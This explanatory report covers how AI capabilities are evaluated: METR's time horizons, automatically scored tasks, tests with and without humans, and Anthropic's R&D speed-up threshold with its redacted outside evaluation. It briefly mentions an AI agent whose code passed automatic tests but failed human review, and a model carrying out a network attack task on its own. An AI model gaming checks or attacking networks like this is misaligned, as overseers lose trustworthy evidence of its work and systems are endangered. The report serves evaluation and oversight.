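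METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. This means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself needs. People often misread such a figure as the time a model can work on its own. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent on Zero Energy were hours of autonomous work, so they can't be compared with a time horizon.

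A success rate of one half is also too low for most jobs. METR put the same model's 80% time horizon at about 1 hour and 10 minutes. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The two published horizons imply that *k* is about 0.6. On that curve, the model would complete about 93% of tasks that take people 10 minutes and about 40% of those that take them 24 hours. An employer might find the model unreliable for anything longer than an hour. Someone worried about misuse would notice that it sometimes completes tasks far beyond its 12-hour horizon.

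The result also depends on the kind of task. These tests usually use automatic scoring, which can miss faults a person would notice. When METR ran an AI agent on real software tasks in 2025, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved greatly since then, but a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks could still overstate how much usable work a model produces.

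### Should safety tests compare AI with people?

Time horizons and expert scores both require testers to measure people, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers want to keep these comparisons and improve the baselines, as Wei and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues do in their reporting standards. This makes particular sense for biological and chemical weapons, where part of the danger is that a model could supply expertise few people have. Zero Energy had no human baseline, so AISI could not say how much harder the network was than its earlier ones. Times from human experts on each network would have given AISI a common scale.

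Human comparisons become less useful once models far outperform the experts, because every new model then gets the same result. They are also unnecessary for some thresholds, such as the Critical rating, which AISI could support without knowing how human attackers would have done.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should shift their attention to people working with AI, and measure how much better a person or team does with the model than without it. They consider tests for bioweapons misuse an early example, since the danger comes from a person using the model, and they warn that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

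AI can help or hinder the people who use it, so a model's solo score is a poor predictor of how well people will perform with it. In one study that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. Another found that adding an AI to a team often reduced coordination and trust. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

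The main objection to such tests is cost. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the model alone for screening, simulated users for development, and tests with real people for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue, and that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need thorough testing on their own.

A third option is to measure the effects of AI directly, including the harm it does. In May 2026, METR compared several ways to measure AI's effects on work. Controlled trials are rigorous but very expensive, and their results can be hard to relate to the outcomes people care about. Data from ordinary use is cheap and covers many tasks, but the people who choose to use AI for a task may differ from those who don't. Surveys are useful, but people have trouble answering complex numerical questions accurately.

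Measuring harm directly avoids the question of whether a test score means anything outside the test. But once there is enough harm to measure, a threshold can no longer prevent it, and nobody can ethically run a trial in which volunteers build a weapon. Records of actual harm are more useful for checking whether earlier tests and safeguards worked.

For decisions about dangerous abilities, testing the model alone is enough if it succeeds, as it was with Zero Energy, because an attacker who would only get in the way can let the model work alone. If the model fails alone, it could still be dangerous, because a person might supply the step it missed. Tests with people are most worthwhile in that case.

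### A speed-up close to two

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, and even a good test of a single model would not be enough to show whether it has been met. Zinner explains that the company's policy applies when a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling.

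According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating how fast its models were improving. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

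"Twice as fast" is a fair summary of the estimate, but it refers to progress on well-specified tasks. The interval also extends well below and above two, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly two.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score.

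Those forecasts became important five days later, on 10 November, when Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

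A headline reading "Anthropic's AI crosses safety threshold" would therefore have been misleading, because by the company's own account no released model had crossed it. "Anthropic's latest model is below the threshold" would have been accurate but left out the company's decision. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because a speed-up shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one such speed-up only after it happened. But outsiders can't assess a decision based on forecasts they haven't seen.

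Other figures for AI's effect on Anthropic's research are even easier to misread. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the lack of public information about the survey behind an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, since almost none was available. If the claim was true, the situation was radical, but outsiders could not tell what the claim meant.

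### What evaluators inside a company can correct

METR could write its assessment because Anthropic had given METR staff inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as similar to an employee's and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR staff equipment and office space but kept the right to require some redactions.

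Evaluators with this access can catch a public statement that is accurate but misleading. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report would hardly have guessed that it was so close to two.

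In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, although most researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

Outside reviewers can also challenge weak arguments. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

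Access to unreleased models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Someone testing only public models could not have made that correction.

But evaluators can't remove uncertainty that the company shares. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Evaluators may also miss deliberate deception. After a pilot review in 2025, METR warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

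Other researchers also cannot easily repeat METR's estimate, because it depends on internal data that nobody else can analyze without Anthropic's permission. A second team therefore could not check it the way Martínez checked GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

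Evaluators who work at a company's invitation also cannot make it publish evidence or delay a model. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.
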